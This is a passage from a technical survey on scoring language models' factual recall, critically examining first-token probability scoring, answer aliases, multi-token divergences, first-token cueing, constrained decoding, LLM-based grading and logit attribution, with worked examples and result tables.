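For split answers, the relevant count is how many different tokens can begin one answer. Yeom and colleagues built their sets of 12 to 20 tokens from the accepted names in TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which typically list 5 to 20 names per question. Six forms of each name give 30 to 120 strings, many of which begin with the same token.

Those 12 to 20 tokens represent fewer different names, because one name can contribute several tokens. For example, if an answer's only name is "Paris", its original and capitalized forms are identical, so the six forms reduce to four: "Paris" and "paris", each with and without a leading space. These can begin with four different tokens, even though the answer has no alias. If every name contributed four tokens, 12 to 20 tokens would represent only three to five different beginnings.

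The number of aliases is also a poor guide to the number of distinct first tokens. TriviaQA lists normalized copies of its aliases alongside the originals, so one name can appear twice with only its capitals or punctuation changed. Two different names can also begin with the same token, as "United States" and "United States of America" do, so the second adds nothing to the first-token set.

Yeom and colleagues measured how many of these tokens a model actually uses with a quantity they call Spread. It is the square of the pooled first-token probability divided by the sum of the individual tokens' squared probabilities. Spread is 1 when one token has all the pooled probability, and k when k tokens share it equally. In the earlier example, "United" had 0.25, "America" 0.15 and "USA" 0.12, so Spread is 0.52²/(0.25² + 0.15² + 0.12²), or about 2.7, close to the 3 that equal probabilities would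 give.

The measured values were usually lower. Yeom and colleagues looked at wrong answers where the right answer's possible first tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2 but the model started with a token outside that set. From the smallest model to the largest, the average Spread fell from 1.91 to 1.11 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 1.83 to 1.18 in the corresponding Llama models. A set of 12 to 20 possible tokens was therefore equivalent to only one or two in practice. This suggests that the size of a first-token set greatly overstates how widely a model divides its probability, although the averages come from a selected group of errors and don't show how often answers are split in general.

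Spread also leaves out any beginning missing from the alias list, which has gaps even for famous places. The scoring that Rohweder and colleagues used rejects "Delhi" for New Delhi, as well as "Sao" for São Paulo.

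## Generated answers that start correctly and end wrong

Researchers have to grade a model's complete answers to find out how often it starts with the right token and then names something else. Yeom and colleagues did this for 18 Qwen and Llama models, half of them instruction-tuned. Each model answered 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open using greedy decoding.

### Multi-token divergences

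Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a multi-token divergence if it begins with a token in the right answer's first-token set. In their example, the generated answer is "Adam Levine", the singer, and the right answer is "Adam Smith". They counted only cases with a pooled first-token probability of at least 0.2.

Llama-3.1-70B Instruct produced 610 divergences. Above the same probability threshold, it produced 1,288 correct answers. The share of wrong answers among those that started correctly is then about

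610 / (610 + 1,288) = 32%

Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, had 372 divergences and 202 correct answers, which gives 372/574, or 65%. The calculation is approximate because the 1,288 and 202 correct answers had to reach the threshold but did not have to start with a token in the set. Removing any that started with a token outside the set would raise the percentages. The calculation also ignores answers that started correctly with a pooled probability below 0.2.

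The table covers all nine instruction-tuned models. Its last column gives the percentage of divergences whose first two tokens could still begin an accepted form of the right answer.

| Model | Divergences | Correct answers | Share wrong | Still matching after two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 372 | 202 | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 369 | 280 | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 461 | 703 | 40% | 67% |
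| Qwen3.5-9B | 539 | 840 | 39% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 663 | 1,044 | 39% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 317 | 403 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 420 | 904 | 32% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 941 | 34% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 610 | 1,288 | 32% | 83% |

The share of wrong answers is highest in the smallest models but stays between 32% and 40% in every model with 3B or more parameters. Wrong answers are also common when the first-token probability is high. Of the 840 answers that Qwen3.5-9B gave with a pooled probability of 0.8 or more, about 262 (31%) were graded wrong.

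Scoring a second token would catch few of the large models' errors. Yeom and colleagues call a divergence Type A if its first two tokens match the start of an accepted name, and Type B if the second token rules out the right answer. "Adam Lambert" for Adam Smith is Type B. In Llama-3.1-70B, 83% of the 610 divergences, or about 506, are Type A. If every correct answer also passes a two-token test, 506/(506 + 1,288), or 28%, of the answers that pass are wrong, down from 32% with one token. The second token helps more with Qwen3.5-0.8B, where the share falls from 65% to 45% by the same calculation.

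Entropy helps explain why the second token adds so little information. After the first token of a Type A divergence, Llama-3.1-70B's average entropy was only 0.10, compared with 0.59 for Type B. The second token in Type A divergences was therefore almost entirely predictable.

### How reliable the count is

The grading rule would mark the paper's own examples of wrong answers as correct. Yeom and colleagues count a response as correct if it contains an accepted name as a substring. "George Washington Carver" contains "George Washington", so the rule would accept it as an answer naming the first president. Yet they use this response to illustrate Type A divergences, which are wrong answers by definition. Their other two examples, "New York Times" for New York and "Saint Petersburg Beach" for Saint Petersburg, have the same problem. The count therefore misses errors in which the model extends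 the right answer into the name of something else, so the 506 Type A cases must be of some other kind.

Some may be different names that share a long opening with the listed answer, such as "University of Oxford" for "University of Cambridge". Others may be correct answers in a form the dataset doesn't list. When Sok and colleagues checked their own grader by hand, they found correct responses such as "1776" for a date written 1776-07-04 and "Fraternals" for fraternal twins. Both begin like the listed answer but would fail a substring test unless the dataset also listed a shorter form.

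Some Type A divergences may also be correct answers that were cut off. Yeom and colleagues don't report how many tokens they let the models generate, and a short limit could have stopped a correct name before it was complete. The low accuracy they report gives some reason to suspect that they missed correct answers. They scored Llama-3.1-70B Instruct at 44.7% on the two question sets combined. Sok and colleagues, who used a different prompt and had another language model grade the answers, scored it at 90.9% on TriviaQA and 54.0% on NQ-Open. By that measure, any mix of the two sets would have scored above 44.7%.

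Generic opening words may also inflate the count. Yeom and colleagues list "answer" and "The" as the most common first tokens of their instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models. "Answer" may not be the literal word but a label for the first token of whatever answer the model gave. "The" is a more likely source of false matches. An alias such as "The Netherlands" puts "The" in the first-token set, so a response that opens with "The answer is" appears to start correctly. Most such responses would stop matching at the second token, which would make them Type B. They could explain many of the divergences in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where 56% are Type B, but only a small part of those in Llama-3.1-70B, where 17% are Type B.

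Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found a lower rate in a separate experiment, reported in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*. They tested eight models of 1B to 8B parameters on 500 questions each from PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. They checked for the first token of one listed name, allowed 16 tokens of output, and accepted a response if it contained an accepted name as whole words. Across all eight models, 132 of the 830 answers with the right first token (16%) were wrong. The rate for individual models ranged from 12% to 24%.

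Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning. The share was 13% for Ruscio and Thompson. Yeom and colleagues counted 435 divergences and 885 correct answers, which gives 33%. Different questions may explain part of the gap. A wrong answer also has more chances to match a set of 12 to 20 tokens than a single token. Neither figure includes cases like George Washington Carver, because a whole-word test accepts them too.

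### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues tested whether the correct first token is enough for a model to give the correct answer. In their method, First-Token Cueing, they placed the first token of the listed answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue by greedy decoding. A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged the complete response against the accepted names. They tested 16 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their main results exclude single-token answers, because the cue would contain the whole answer.

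The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors on the three English question sets. It also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but every model gained more than three times as many correct answers as it lost. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, so the benefit does not come from merely starting the response for the model.

Between 51% and 78% of the errors therefore remained even though the response now began with the right token. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models with and without the cue.

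| Question set | Gemma-3 4B | With cue | Llama-3.1-70B | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54.1% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 94.9% |
| NQ-Open | 24.2% | 41.5% | 53.9% | 70.0% |
| WebQuestions | 35.8% | 53.1% | 52.6% | 64.2% |

First-token scoring would count every cued response as correct, but on NQ-Open, 30% of the cued responses from Llama-3.1-70B were wrong, as were more than half of those from Gemma-3 4B.

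These percentages overstate how often the problem arises without a cue, because a model that chooses the right first token by itself is more likely to know the rest of the name than one that has to be given it. Sok and colleagues also recorded how often a wrong answer had begun with the listed answer's first token before they supplied any cue. The average over the 16 models was only 7.4% of errors. In the earlier count, divergences made up 37% of Llama-3.1-70B's errors (610 of 1,659) and 14% of Qwen3.5-0.8B's 2,751 errors. That count used wider first-token sets and stricter grading, which probably explain much of the difference, and one third is probably too high as a general estimate of how often a correct start leads to a wrong answer.

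Ruscio and Thompson got a similar result by changing the model's internal state instead of its response. On questions where the right first token did not rank first, they raised that token's score to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The model then produced the token in 83% to 93% of cases, but gave a correct full answer in only 31% to 38%. Some of those correct answers began with a different accepted name, so the ratio of the two percentages is not the exact share of right starts that led to correct answers.

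Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when the cue contains the whole answer. When the listed answer was a single token, the cue contained all of it, yet accuracy was between 86% and 93%. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the model kept writing. For example, Llama-3.1-8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River" and "Cow" into "Cowpox". Sok and colleagues also supplied progressively longer beginnings of multi-token answers, up to the complete answer. For the largest model of each family, 15% to 19% of the original errors remained with every one of these cues. In these cases, the model must have continued past the answer or the judge rejected a correct response.

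### What the first token leaves open

The errors that the cue does correct are harder to interpret, because the model might have retrieved a fact it had failed to produce, or it might have used the cue as a hint and guessed. In an example from Sok and colleagues, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact.

The first analysis tested whether the cue helps most when its token belongs to only one answer in the dataset. For comparison, the model completed each of its own likely first tokens, which together held 95% of the probability, and a question counted as correct if any completion was right. The table covers only the questions for which none of these tokens could begin the listed answer, and gives the cue's advantage over the comparison in percentage points.

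| Answers in the dataset that share the first token | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unique) | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| 2–5 | +15.8 | +14.3 |
| 6–20 | +15.3 | +10.3 |
| 21 or more | +0.6 | +1.6 |

If the cue helped only by identifying the answer, unique tokens should give the largest advantage. They don't, and Sok and colleagues take this as evidence that the model combines the token with what it knows about the question. But unique first tokens may belong to rarer names that the model is less likely to know, which could also explain the pattern. The last row, where at least 20 other answers begin with the same token, is easier to interpret. Supplying such a token, for example a common first name, gave almost no advantage over the model's own candidates.

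The crossed-cue control addresses guessing more directly. Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions whose answers are cities, and cued each question with its own first token and with its partner's. The partner's token could not begin any accepted answer to the question. They compared pairs in which the model initially gave the correct and incorrect tokens similar probabilities. Because every token was correct for one question and incorrect for the other, a token that is easy to continue in any context could not favour the correct cues overall.

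Llama-3.1-8B changed its original answer on 74% of questions when given the correct first token and on 78% when given an incorrect one. Most responses to the incorrect token were still answers of the right type, so the model tends to complete whatever token it is given into a plausible answer. But its continuations had lower entropy, which indicates more confidence, after the correct token on 66.7% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figures for the other three models were 60.0%, 64.2% and 65.0%. This suggests that the models encoded some information about the right answer beyond its type. The preference is too weak to show that they encoded the right answer in every case, or that the first token alone determined what followed.

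Competing answers can share a first token, so a first token rules out answers more reliably than it identifies one. An answer that the model completes easily isn't necessarily correct either. In every model tested in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the second token of a two-token answer needed fewer layers than the first, even when the answer was wrong.

### Scoring complete answers

Rohweder and colleagues point out that first-token scoring in effect tests a relation in which every answer has been cut to its first token. The direct remedy is to score the complete answer, either by having the model generate it and grading the text or by calculating the probability of each complete listed name. Each method has its own errors and drawbacks.

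Generation needs a rule for when to stop. A limit that is too short cuts off correct names, while one that is too long lets the model add an explanation or other names, which makes grading harder. The simplest grading methods make opposite mistakes. Exact matching rejects correct answers that aren't on the list of accepted answers. In a question-answering test described in *GraphSkillAA* (2026), the model's answer "Manuel Noriega" was marked wrong because the reference was "Noriega". Substring matching accepts that answer, but it also accepts "George Washington Carver" when the reference is "George Washington". *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in models that process images and text, adds that substring matching favours long responses, because their reasoning may happen to mention the reference answer.

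Small changes in the matching rule can affect the results. An early version of Ruscio and Thompson's program also accepted empty responses and responses that were only part of the listed answer, so "George" would have passed for George Washington. Correcting these errors changed the grades on 10 to 16 of the 500 questions for each model, a large number for the weakest model, which answered only 69 correctly after the correction.

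A language model can grade answers more flexibly, but the judge in Sok and colleagues' study had more parameters than any model it graded. An author checked 200 of its verdicts and agreed with 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had rejected a correct response, such as "United Kingdom and Ireland" where the reference was "United Kingdom". By contrast, *MemLens* reports that its judge was too lenient with answers of one to three words, the usual length in factual recall, and had to correct for this. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that a judge with a list of reference answers inherits the gaps in the list, and cites earlier work in which judges without a list gave too much credit to wrong answers.

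Scoring the probability of the full answer avoids grading generated text, but it still depends on a list of names and a stop probability, and it favours short answers. How a name is split into tokens also matters. When Sok and colleagues started responses with a single letter instead of the token the model would normally use, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. In one case the correct answer was George Carlin, but Llama-3.1-8B, given "G", wrote "Gore Vidal". Ruscio and Thompson reduced this risk by tokenizing the prompt and answer together.

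When answers differ from the first token onward, comparing them requires the product of all their token probabilities, including the first. In their search over first characters, Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete 36 beginnings for each question, one for each letter and digit. The candidates included a correct answer for 64.2% of questions. Choosing the candidate with the highest full-answer probability gave 52.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for greedy decoding. Leaving out the first token's probability lowered accuracy to 45.7%.

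Yeom and colleagues tested how well different scores separate Qwen3.5-9B's correct responses from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pooled first-token probability reached 0.887, while the average log probability of the whole generated response reached 0.806. They calculated the first score from the accepted names of the right answer and the second only from what the model wrote, so first-token probability's advantage may come from access to the right answer rather than from the use of one token. A fair comparison would set first-token probability against the full-answer probability of the same accepted names.

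Researchers who need a first-token score for work on internal states can still generate complete answers to check it. Before running their main analysis, Ruscio and Thompson required that more than 70% of a model's fully correct answers begin with an accepted first token. All eight models passed, at 96% or higher. This check can detect correct answers that begin unexpectedly, but it misses wrong answers that begin as expected. The reverse check measures how many of the answers that begin with the listed first token are correct, which was only 76% to 88% in the same eight models.

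## Correct answers that start with an unexpected token

A model can also know an answer but begin it with a token that the researcher isn't looking for. Natural Questions, the collection behind NQ-Open, lists only "Timothy Donald Cook" as the chief executive of Apple. The answer "Tim Cook" therefore fails an exact match, as Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber point out in *What's in a Name?* (2021). First-token scoring has the same problem if "Tim" and "Timothy" are different tokens, because the researcher looks up only "Timothy".

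In this example the output is correct and only the score is wrong, so adding "Tim Cook" to the accepted names fixes the problem. But a split answer can also make the output wrong, as in the earlier example where "China" beat each of the three names for the United States. Accepting more names wouldn't correct that output.

### Surface-form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests. A surface form is one way of writing an answer. Because all strings share a fixed total of probability, each surface form takes some away from the others. When a question asks for the most populous nation in North America and offers "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. If the test writes "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to name the country.

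One remedy is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:". A rare name has a low probability in both places, so the division removes much of its disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA. At every model size, the method was best or tied for best on more than 60% of the datasets.

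The division also penalizes common phrases in general, so a higher score doesn't establish that competing names caused the original errors. Holtzman and colleagues therefore ran a test that removed the competition. One question in the COPA dataset is whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3 AM". They compared the probability of one fixed sentence, "the bar closed", after each reason, instead of comparing the probabilities of the two reasons. All their main scoring methods then had the same accuracy, so they concluded that competition had been the main cause of the earlier differences in accuracy.

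That agreement was guaranteed, because the correction divides both scores by the same number when the scored sentence is fixed. A better test is whether uncorrected probability became more accurate once the competition was removed. It did in four of the eight models, but became less accurate in three and stayed the same in one. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide some benefit, but the experiment gives only weak support for competition as the main cause.

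Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that unlisted synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-tuned models when the prompt showed the choices and two worked examples. Moving more probability onto the listed choices didn't reliably improve accuracy. Two models without instruction tuning, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the listed choices had the least probability. The correction by division usually made the strongest models worse, but it always helped when the prompt left out the choices.

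Factual recall prompts normally don't list the answer choices, so these results don't rule out the problem there. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* still treats it as a concern in 2026, and handles it with consistent formatting and leading spaces. Dividing by a baseline is a poor substitute for pooling because it doesn't add together the probabilities of an answer's different names. It also lowers the score of an answer that is right for many different questions, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note.

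### Selection failures

Yeom and colleagues looked for split answers in factual recall. They call a wrong answer a first-token selection failure if the right answer's first-token set has a pooled probability of at least 0.2 but the model starts with a token outside the set. The divergences in the previous section differ because they start with a token inside it. Selection failures made up 2.9% to 10.2% of each instruction-tuned model's errors, across nine models.

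In the paper's main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, but the model began with "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which had a probability of 0.312. "Saint" had a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131, and "St" 0.115. These last three add up to 0.490, while the paper gives a total of 0.501, so other tokens in the set presumably account for the remaining 0.011.

A researcher who scores only "Saint" compares its probability of 0.244 with 0.312 for "Mos" and concludes that the model doesn't know the answer. The pooled probability reverses the order, provided the tokens in the set lead to the cathedral's name. "C" could begin many names, and "Saint" also begins Saint Petersburg. Without the 0.131 on "C", the total would be 0.370, which is still higher than the probability of "Mos". If half the probability on "Saint" were also excluded because it belonged to other answers, the total would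 fall to about 0.248, below "Mos".

Whether the model knows the answer also depends on the definition of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues compare individual names and require every correct one to score higher than every plausible wrong answer. They argue, for example, that a model should recognize both "NYC" and "New York City" as correct. If the score is the answer's probability and "Mos" always leads to "Moscow", then none of the cathedral's three beginnings can lead to a name that scores higher than "Moscow". The model therefore fails completely when names are compared one at a time, but succeeds when the probabilities of the correct names are added together.

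### How much of the failure is due to splitting

Yeom and colleagues compared 128 selection failures in Qwen3.5-9B Instruct with 840 correct answers that also had a pooled probability of at least 0.2. The right answer's most probable token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. In the main text, they present this as evidence that the model spreads the right answer's probability over several names when it fails.

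An appendix to the same paper corrects this interpretation. The pooled probability of the right answer averaged about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers, so the two groups were alike only in passing the 0.2 threshold. In the median failure, a single token held about 98% of the pooled probability, so pooling added almost nothing. Yeom and colleagues conclude that splitting plays a secondary role in medium-sized and large instruction-tuned models.

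Part of the gap also follows from how they chose the cases. In a selection failure, a token outside the set must be more probable than any token inside it, so no token for the right answer can reach 0.5. Correct answers have no such limit. Spread, which measures how evenly the set's tokens divide their probability, gives a more direct comparison. It averaged 1.31 in the failures and 1.16 in the correct answers, a much smaller difference.

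Splitting is more common in base models (those without instruction tuning). The table compares the two largest base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The third column gives the share of failures in which one token held at least 95% of the pooled probability. The fourth gives the median ratio of the wrong token's probability to the pooled probability. The last gives the result of a test that grouped tokens during decoding.

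| Model | Failures | One token dominates | Wrong token ÷ pooled total | Recovered by grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B base | 210 | 31.9% | 1.13 | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B Instruct | 170 | 66.5% | 1.45 | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B base | 119 | 29.4% | 1.11 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 114 | 81.6% | 1.65 | 1.8% |

For the decoding test, Yeom and colleagues normalized and grouped the 50 most probable first tokens, then chose the group with the highest total probability instead of the single most probable token. The recovery rates in the table correspond to only 12, 4, 8 and 2 answers out of 3,000 questions for each model.

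The ratios explain why grouping recovers so few failures. A median above 1 means that in at least half of the failures, the wrong token alone had more probability than all the listed beginnings of the right answer combined, so pooling those beginnings could not have changed the outcome. The test may understate how much pooling can help in the remaining cases. If the normalization removed only differences in capitalization and spacing, it would have grouped "Paris" with "paris" but not "Saint" with "C".

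### Pooled probability as a predictor of correctness

Pooled first-token probability seems to predict whether the model's answer is correct much better than the probability of the token the model generated. Yeom and colleagues compared the two using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the AUROC was 0.882 for the pooled probability and 0.740 for the generated token's probability.

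Like the earlier comparison with whole responses, this one is uneven because only the pooled score uses the known answer. Suppose the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral but a model writes "Moscow", with a probability of 0.95 on "Mos" and 0.02 on the cathedral's first tokens. The generated token's probability is 0.95, which wrongly predicts a correct response. The pooled score of 0.02 rightly predicts an error, but only because the researcher already knew which tokens to look up. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their measure can't detect errors in practice.

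A better score that doesn't use the answer would reduce this advantage. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measure how concentrated the probability is among the 100 most probable first tokens. The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when the 100 tokens share it equally. For Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, it reached an AUROC of 0.794 on TriviaQA and 0.887 on PopQA. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Yeom and colleagues, because the questions and grading differ, but they show that a first-token score can predict correctness well without access to the answer.

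This score still falls when a model divides its probability between two ways of starting the same answer, such as "Saint" and "St", as though it were undecided between different answers. To measure how much pooling itself contributes, a researcher would compare the pooled probability with the probability of the listed name's first token alone. Both scores use the known answer and differ only in how many of its names they count.

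### Forcing the model to use listed names

Another remedy is to stop the model from using any name that isn't on the list. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, did this with YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions about 50 relations. They gave every entity one standard name, based on its Wikipedia title. For each question, they used as candidates all the answers the relation has anywhere in the knowledge base. A question about who owns a metro station, for example, would have every listed owner of anything as a candidate. At each step, the model could choose only a token that continued one of the candidates' standard names.

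They compared this with ordinary decoding, graded by exact match. Many questions have several answers, so they used an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers the model gives. They also tested the two Llama models with a list of all 3,643,601 eligible entities, which forced the models to use standard names but did not narrow the choice to one relation.

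| Model | Ordinary decoding | All entities allowed | Only the relation's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

Under the narrowest constraint, the 8B model scored slightly higher than the 70B model did with ordinary decoding. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that standard evaluations underestimate what models know. But most of the 70B model's 13.7-point gain came from narrowing the candidates. The full list added 3.5 points, and limiting the list to one relation added another 10.2. For the 8B model, the two gains were 8.3 and 3.9 points.

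A list limited to one relation gives the model information about the question, because it rules out every answer of the wrong kind. Guessing explains little of the gain, since always giving a relation's most common answer scored only 5.1%. Still, the list can change the answer itself, not just replace an alias with the listed name. When asked for the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, a model answered "Punjabi" without the constraint and "Hindi", the listed answer, with it.

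Even the gain from the full list doesn't measure only the effect of split answers, because some unconstrained responses were full sentences, such as "The Washington Square Arch is made from marble." An exact match would reject these even with a complete list of aliases. Grading the unconstrained answers against each entity's other names would measure the effect of aliases more directly.

Constrained decoding also discards the probability of an answer's other names instead of adding it to the answer's total. In the Saint Basil's example, a list with both "Saint Basil's Cathedral" and "Moscow" would block "St" and "C". That leaves "Saint" at 0.244 and "Mos" at 0.312, so Moscow still ranks first. The cathedral could rank first on a list of only buildings, but only because that list excludes Moscow.

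Constrained decoding can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the standard name is "United States", and a model gives "America" a probability of 0.90 as the first token, "China" 0.02 and "United" 0.01. Ordinary decoding produces a correct alias, but constrained decoding produces "China". The method therefore works best when the model tends to use the standard names, or when the list leaves out the strongest wrong answers.

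### More aliases, more leakage

Adding aliases to the reference list corrects scores without changing what the model writes. Si and colleagues took aliases from Freebase, a knowledge base, and used the Wikipedia aliases already supplied with TriviaQA. The average number of accepted answers per question rose from 1 to about 14 on TriviaQA and from 1.7 to 13 on Natural Questions. Exact-match scores rose by 4.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. Their systems extracted answers from retrieved passages instead of recalling them, but a recalled answer can also use a correct name that is missing from the reference list.

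Si and colleagues checked 50 newly accepted answers from each of three datasets and judged 145 of the 150 correct. The choice of alias source mattered more than these few errors. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, Wikipedia aliases raised the score from 49.3% to 54.1%, while Freebase aliases raised it only to 51.8%, so a single source can miss many valid names.

Aliases caused more errors when Si and colleagues used them to find extra training examples. In a sample of 50 such examples from the SQuAD dataset, 16 were wrong. For a question about which French city a torch relay started in, the knowledge base listed "France" as an alias of "Paris". For a question about the nickname of Everton football club, the accepted answers included "Everton F. C.", the name already in the question.

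First-token scoring adds a further risk, because an alias can be unambiguous as a complete name but not as a first token. For example, Freebase lists "Joe Robbie Stadium" as an alias for Sun Life Stadium in Florida. The alias is safe to add to a list of complete answers, but in a first-token set it becomes "Joe", which also begins "Joe Louis Arena", the name of a venue in Detroit.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.40 to Sun Life Stadium, 0.30 to Joe Louis Arena, and the rest to answers that begin with other tokens. When it answers with Sun Life Stadium, under any of its names, it starts with "Sun" 50% of the time, with "Pro", "Dolphins" or "Land" 30%, and with "Joe" 20%. The table shows how the pooled probability changes as the set grows.

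| First-token set | Completeness | Leakage | Pooled probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Sun, Pro, Dolphins, Land | 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Sun, Pro, Dolphins, Land, Joe | 1.00 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.30 |

The most complete set gives the worst estimate. Adding a token cannot lower completeness or leakage, so extending the set reduces the risk of an underestimate but increases the risk of an overestimate. Adding "Joe" makes the estimate worse here because most of its probability belongs to the other arena. Yeom and colleagues excluded forms that start with a line break for a similar reason, since the line-break token would otherwise have appeared in every answer's set.

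A researcher can include an alias without also counting wrong answers that share its first token by adding up the full-answer probabilities of the accepted names. For example, the probability of "Joe Robbie Stadium" excludes Joe Louis Arena, which also starts with "Joe". This method requires scoring about 14 names for a typical TriviaQA question instead of reading one first-token distribution.

Listing every accepted name for the answer cannot correct for the name the question uses for its subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy also depends on how common that name is, so a model may recall a fact when the subject goes by one name but not by another.

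### Judging the complete answer

A language model used as a judge can accept correct names that aren't on any list. Approximate string matching is a weaker alternative, because similar spelling doesn't guarantee the same meaning. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a station owner listed as "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". The wrong answer "Paris" is more similar to this string than the correct answer "RATP Group".

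The judge's instructions determine how it handles partial matches. The prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) lists the known aliases and instructs the judge to accept abbreviations and different date formats, but to reject related entities, partial overlaps, and answers that are broader or narrower than the reference. These rules would let a judge reject "George Washington Carver" when the reference is George Washington, and still accept "Tim Cook". The paper counts ambiguous verdicts as incorrect, so some errors will still understate models' factual knowledge.

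Recent judges agree with people most of the time. In *ListQA* (2026), human graders labelled 3,313 items from three models' answers. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with them on 92.8% of the items and was slightly stricter overall. Earlier, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found in *PEDANTS* that open-weight judges of the time accepted many wrong answers. They used rules from trivia competitions to train a small classifier that needs less compute. One rule requires answers to be specific enough, so "Europe" is wrong for the location of the Eiffel Tower if the expected answer is "France".

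Even experienced human judges disagree about such cases. Li and colleagues describe a *Jeopardy!* question whose listed answer was "laparoscope". The show's judges first rejected "endoscope" and later accepted it. A model judge can apply the same written rule to every response, but it can't remove this uncertainty.

A judge also grades only the answer the model wrote. If the model answers "Moscow" instead of Saint Basil's Cathedral, the judge correctly marks it wrong, regardless of the probability on "Saint", "St" and "C". To find out whether the cathedral was the more probable answer overall, a researcher still has to add up the probabilities of its complete names.

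## Readouts of internal states and attribution to components

Studies of a model's internals usually examine the model before it has written anything, so there is no answer to grade. The researcher has to choose a token to represent the answer and then work out which parts of the model raised that token's score.

### How components get credit

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to this vector through attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and through an MLP, which processes each position separately. The final vector is the sum of all these additions. To get a token's logit, the model takes the dot product of the final vector and the token's output vector, a fixed list of numbers belonging to that token. (A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.)

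Direct logit attribution divides the logit among the components. If c is the vector that a component added and u(v) is the output vector of token v, then

logit of v = sum over all components of c · u(v)

Each term c · u(v) is one component's contribution to the logit of token v. The formula leaves out the normalization step just before the output. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) treats this step as a simple rescaling. It also divides each attention head's contribution among the positions the head attends to, which separates information about the subject from information about the relation.

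Now suppose the two answers are John Adams and John Tyler. A component's credit for Adams is c · u(John), and its credit for Tyler is also c · u(John). The difference is

c · u(John) − c · u(John) = 0

When two answers share a first token, as John Adams and John Tyler do, every component in every layer contributes zero to the difference between their first-token logits, whichever president the model goes on to name. More elaborate methods that trace the logit difference back through the network don't help, because the difference they start from is always zero. If a head has a credit of 2.0 for "John" and 0.5 for "Thomas", it favours both Adams and Tyler over Jefferson by 1.5. First-token attribution can't show which of the two Johns the head retrieved, or whether it retrieved only a first name.

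A researcher can add "John" to the prompt and repeat the attribution at the branching token, using u(Adams) − u(Tyler). This finds the components that write the surname once the first name is in place. Direct logit attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the output, so it can miss a component that distinguished Adams from Tyler before the model produced "John". Such a component affects the surname only through later attention heads.

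### Credit for an answer with several names

When an answer has several names, the researcher can replace the single token's logit with log M, where M is the pooled first-token probability that Yeom and colleagues calculate from a model's output. A component's credit is then the rate at which log M changes as the component's contribution grows.

If z(v) is the logit of token v and S is the answer's first-token set, the softmax function gives

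log M = log(sum over v in S of e^z(v)) − log(sum over all tokens w of e^z(w))

The second term has a slope of P(v) for any token v. The first has a slope of P(v)/M if v is in the set and zero otherwise. The slope of log M is therefore P(v)/M − P(v) for tokens in the set and −P(v) for all others. Multiplying each slope by the token's output vector and adding up the results gives the gradient with respect to the final vector:

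gradient of log M = ū(S) − ū

Here ū(S) is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors of the tokens in S, and ū is the same average over the whole vocabulary. If we again leave out the normalization step, a component's credit is c · (ū(S) − ū).

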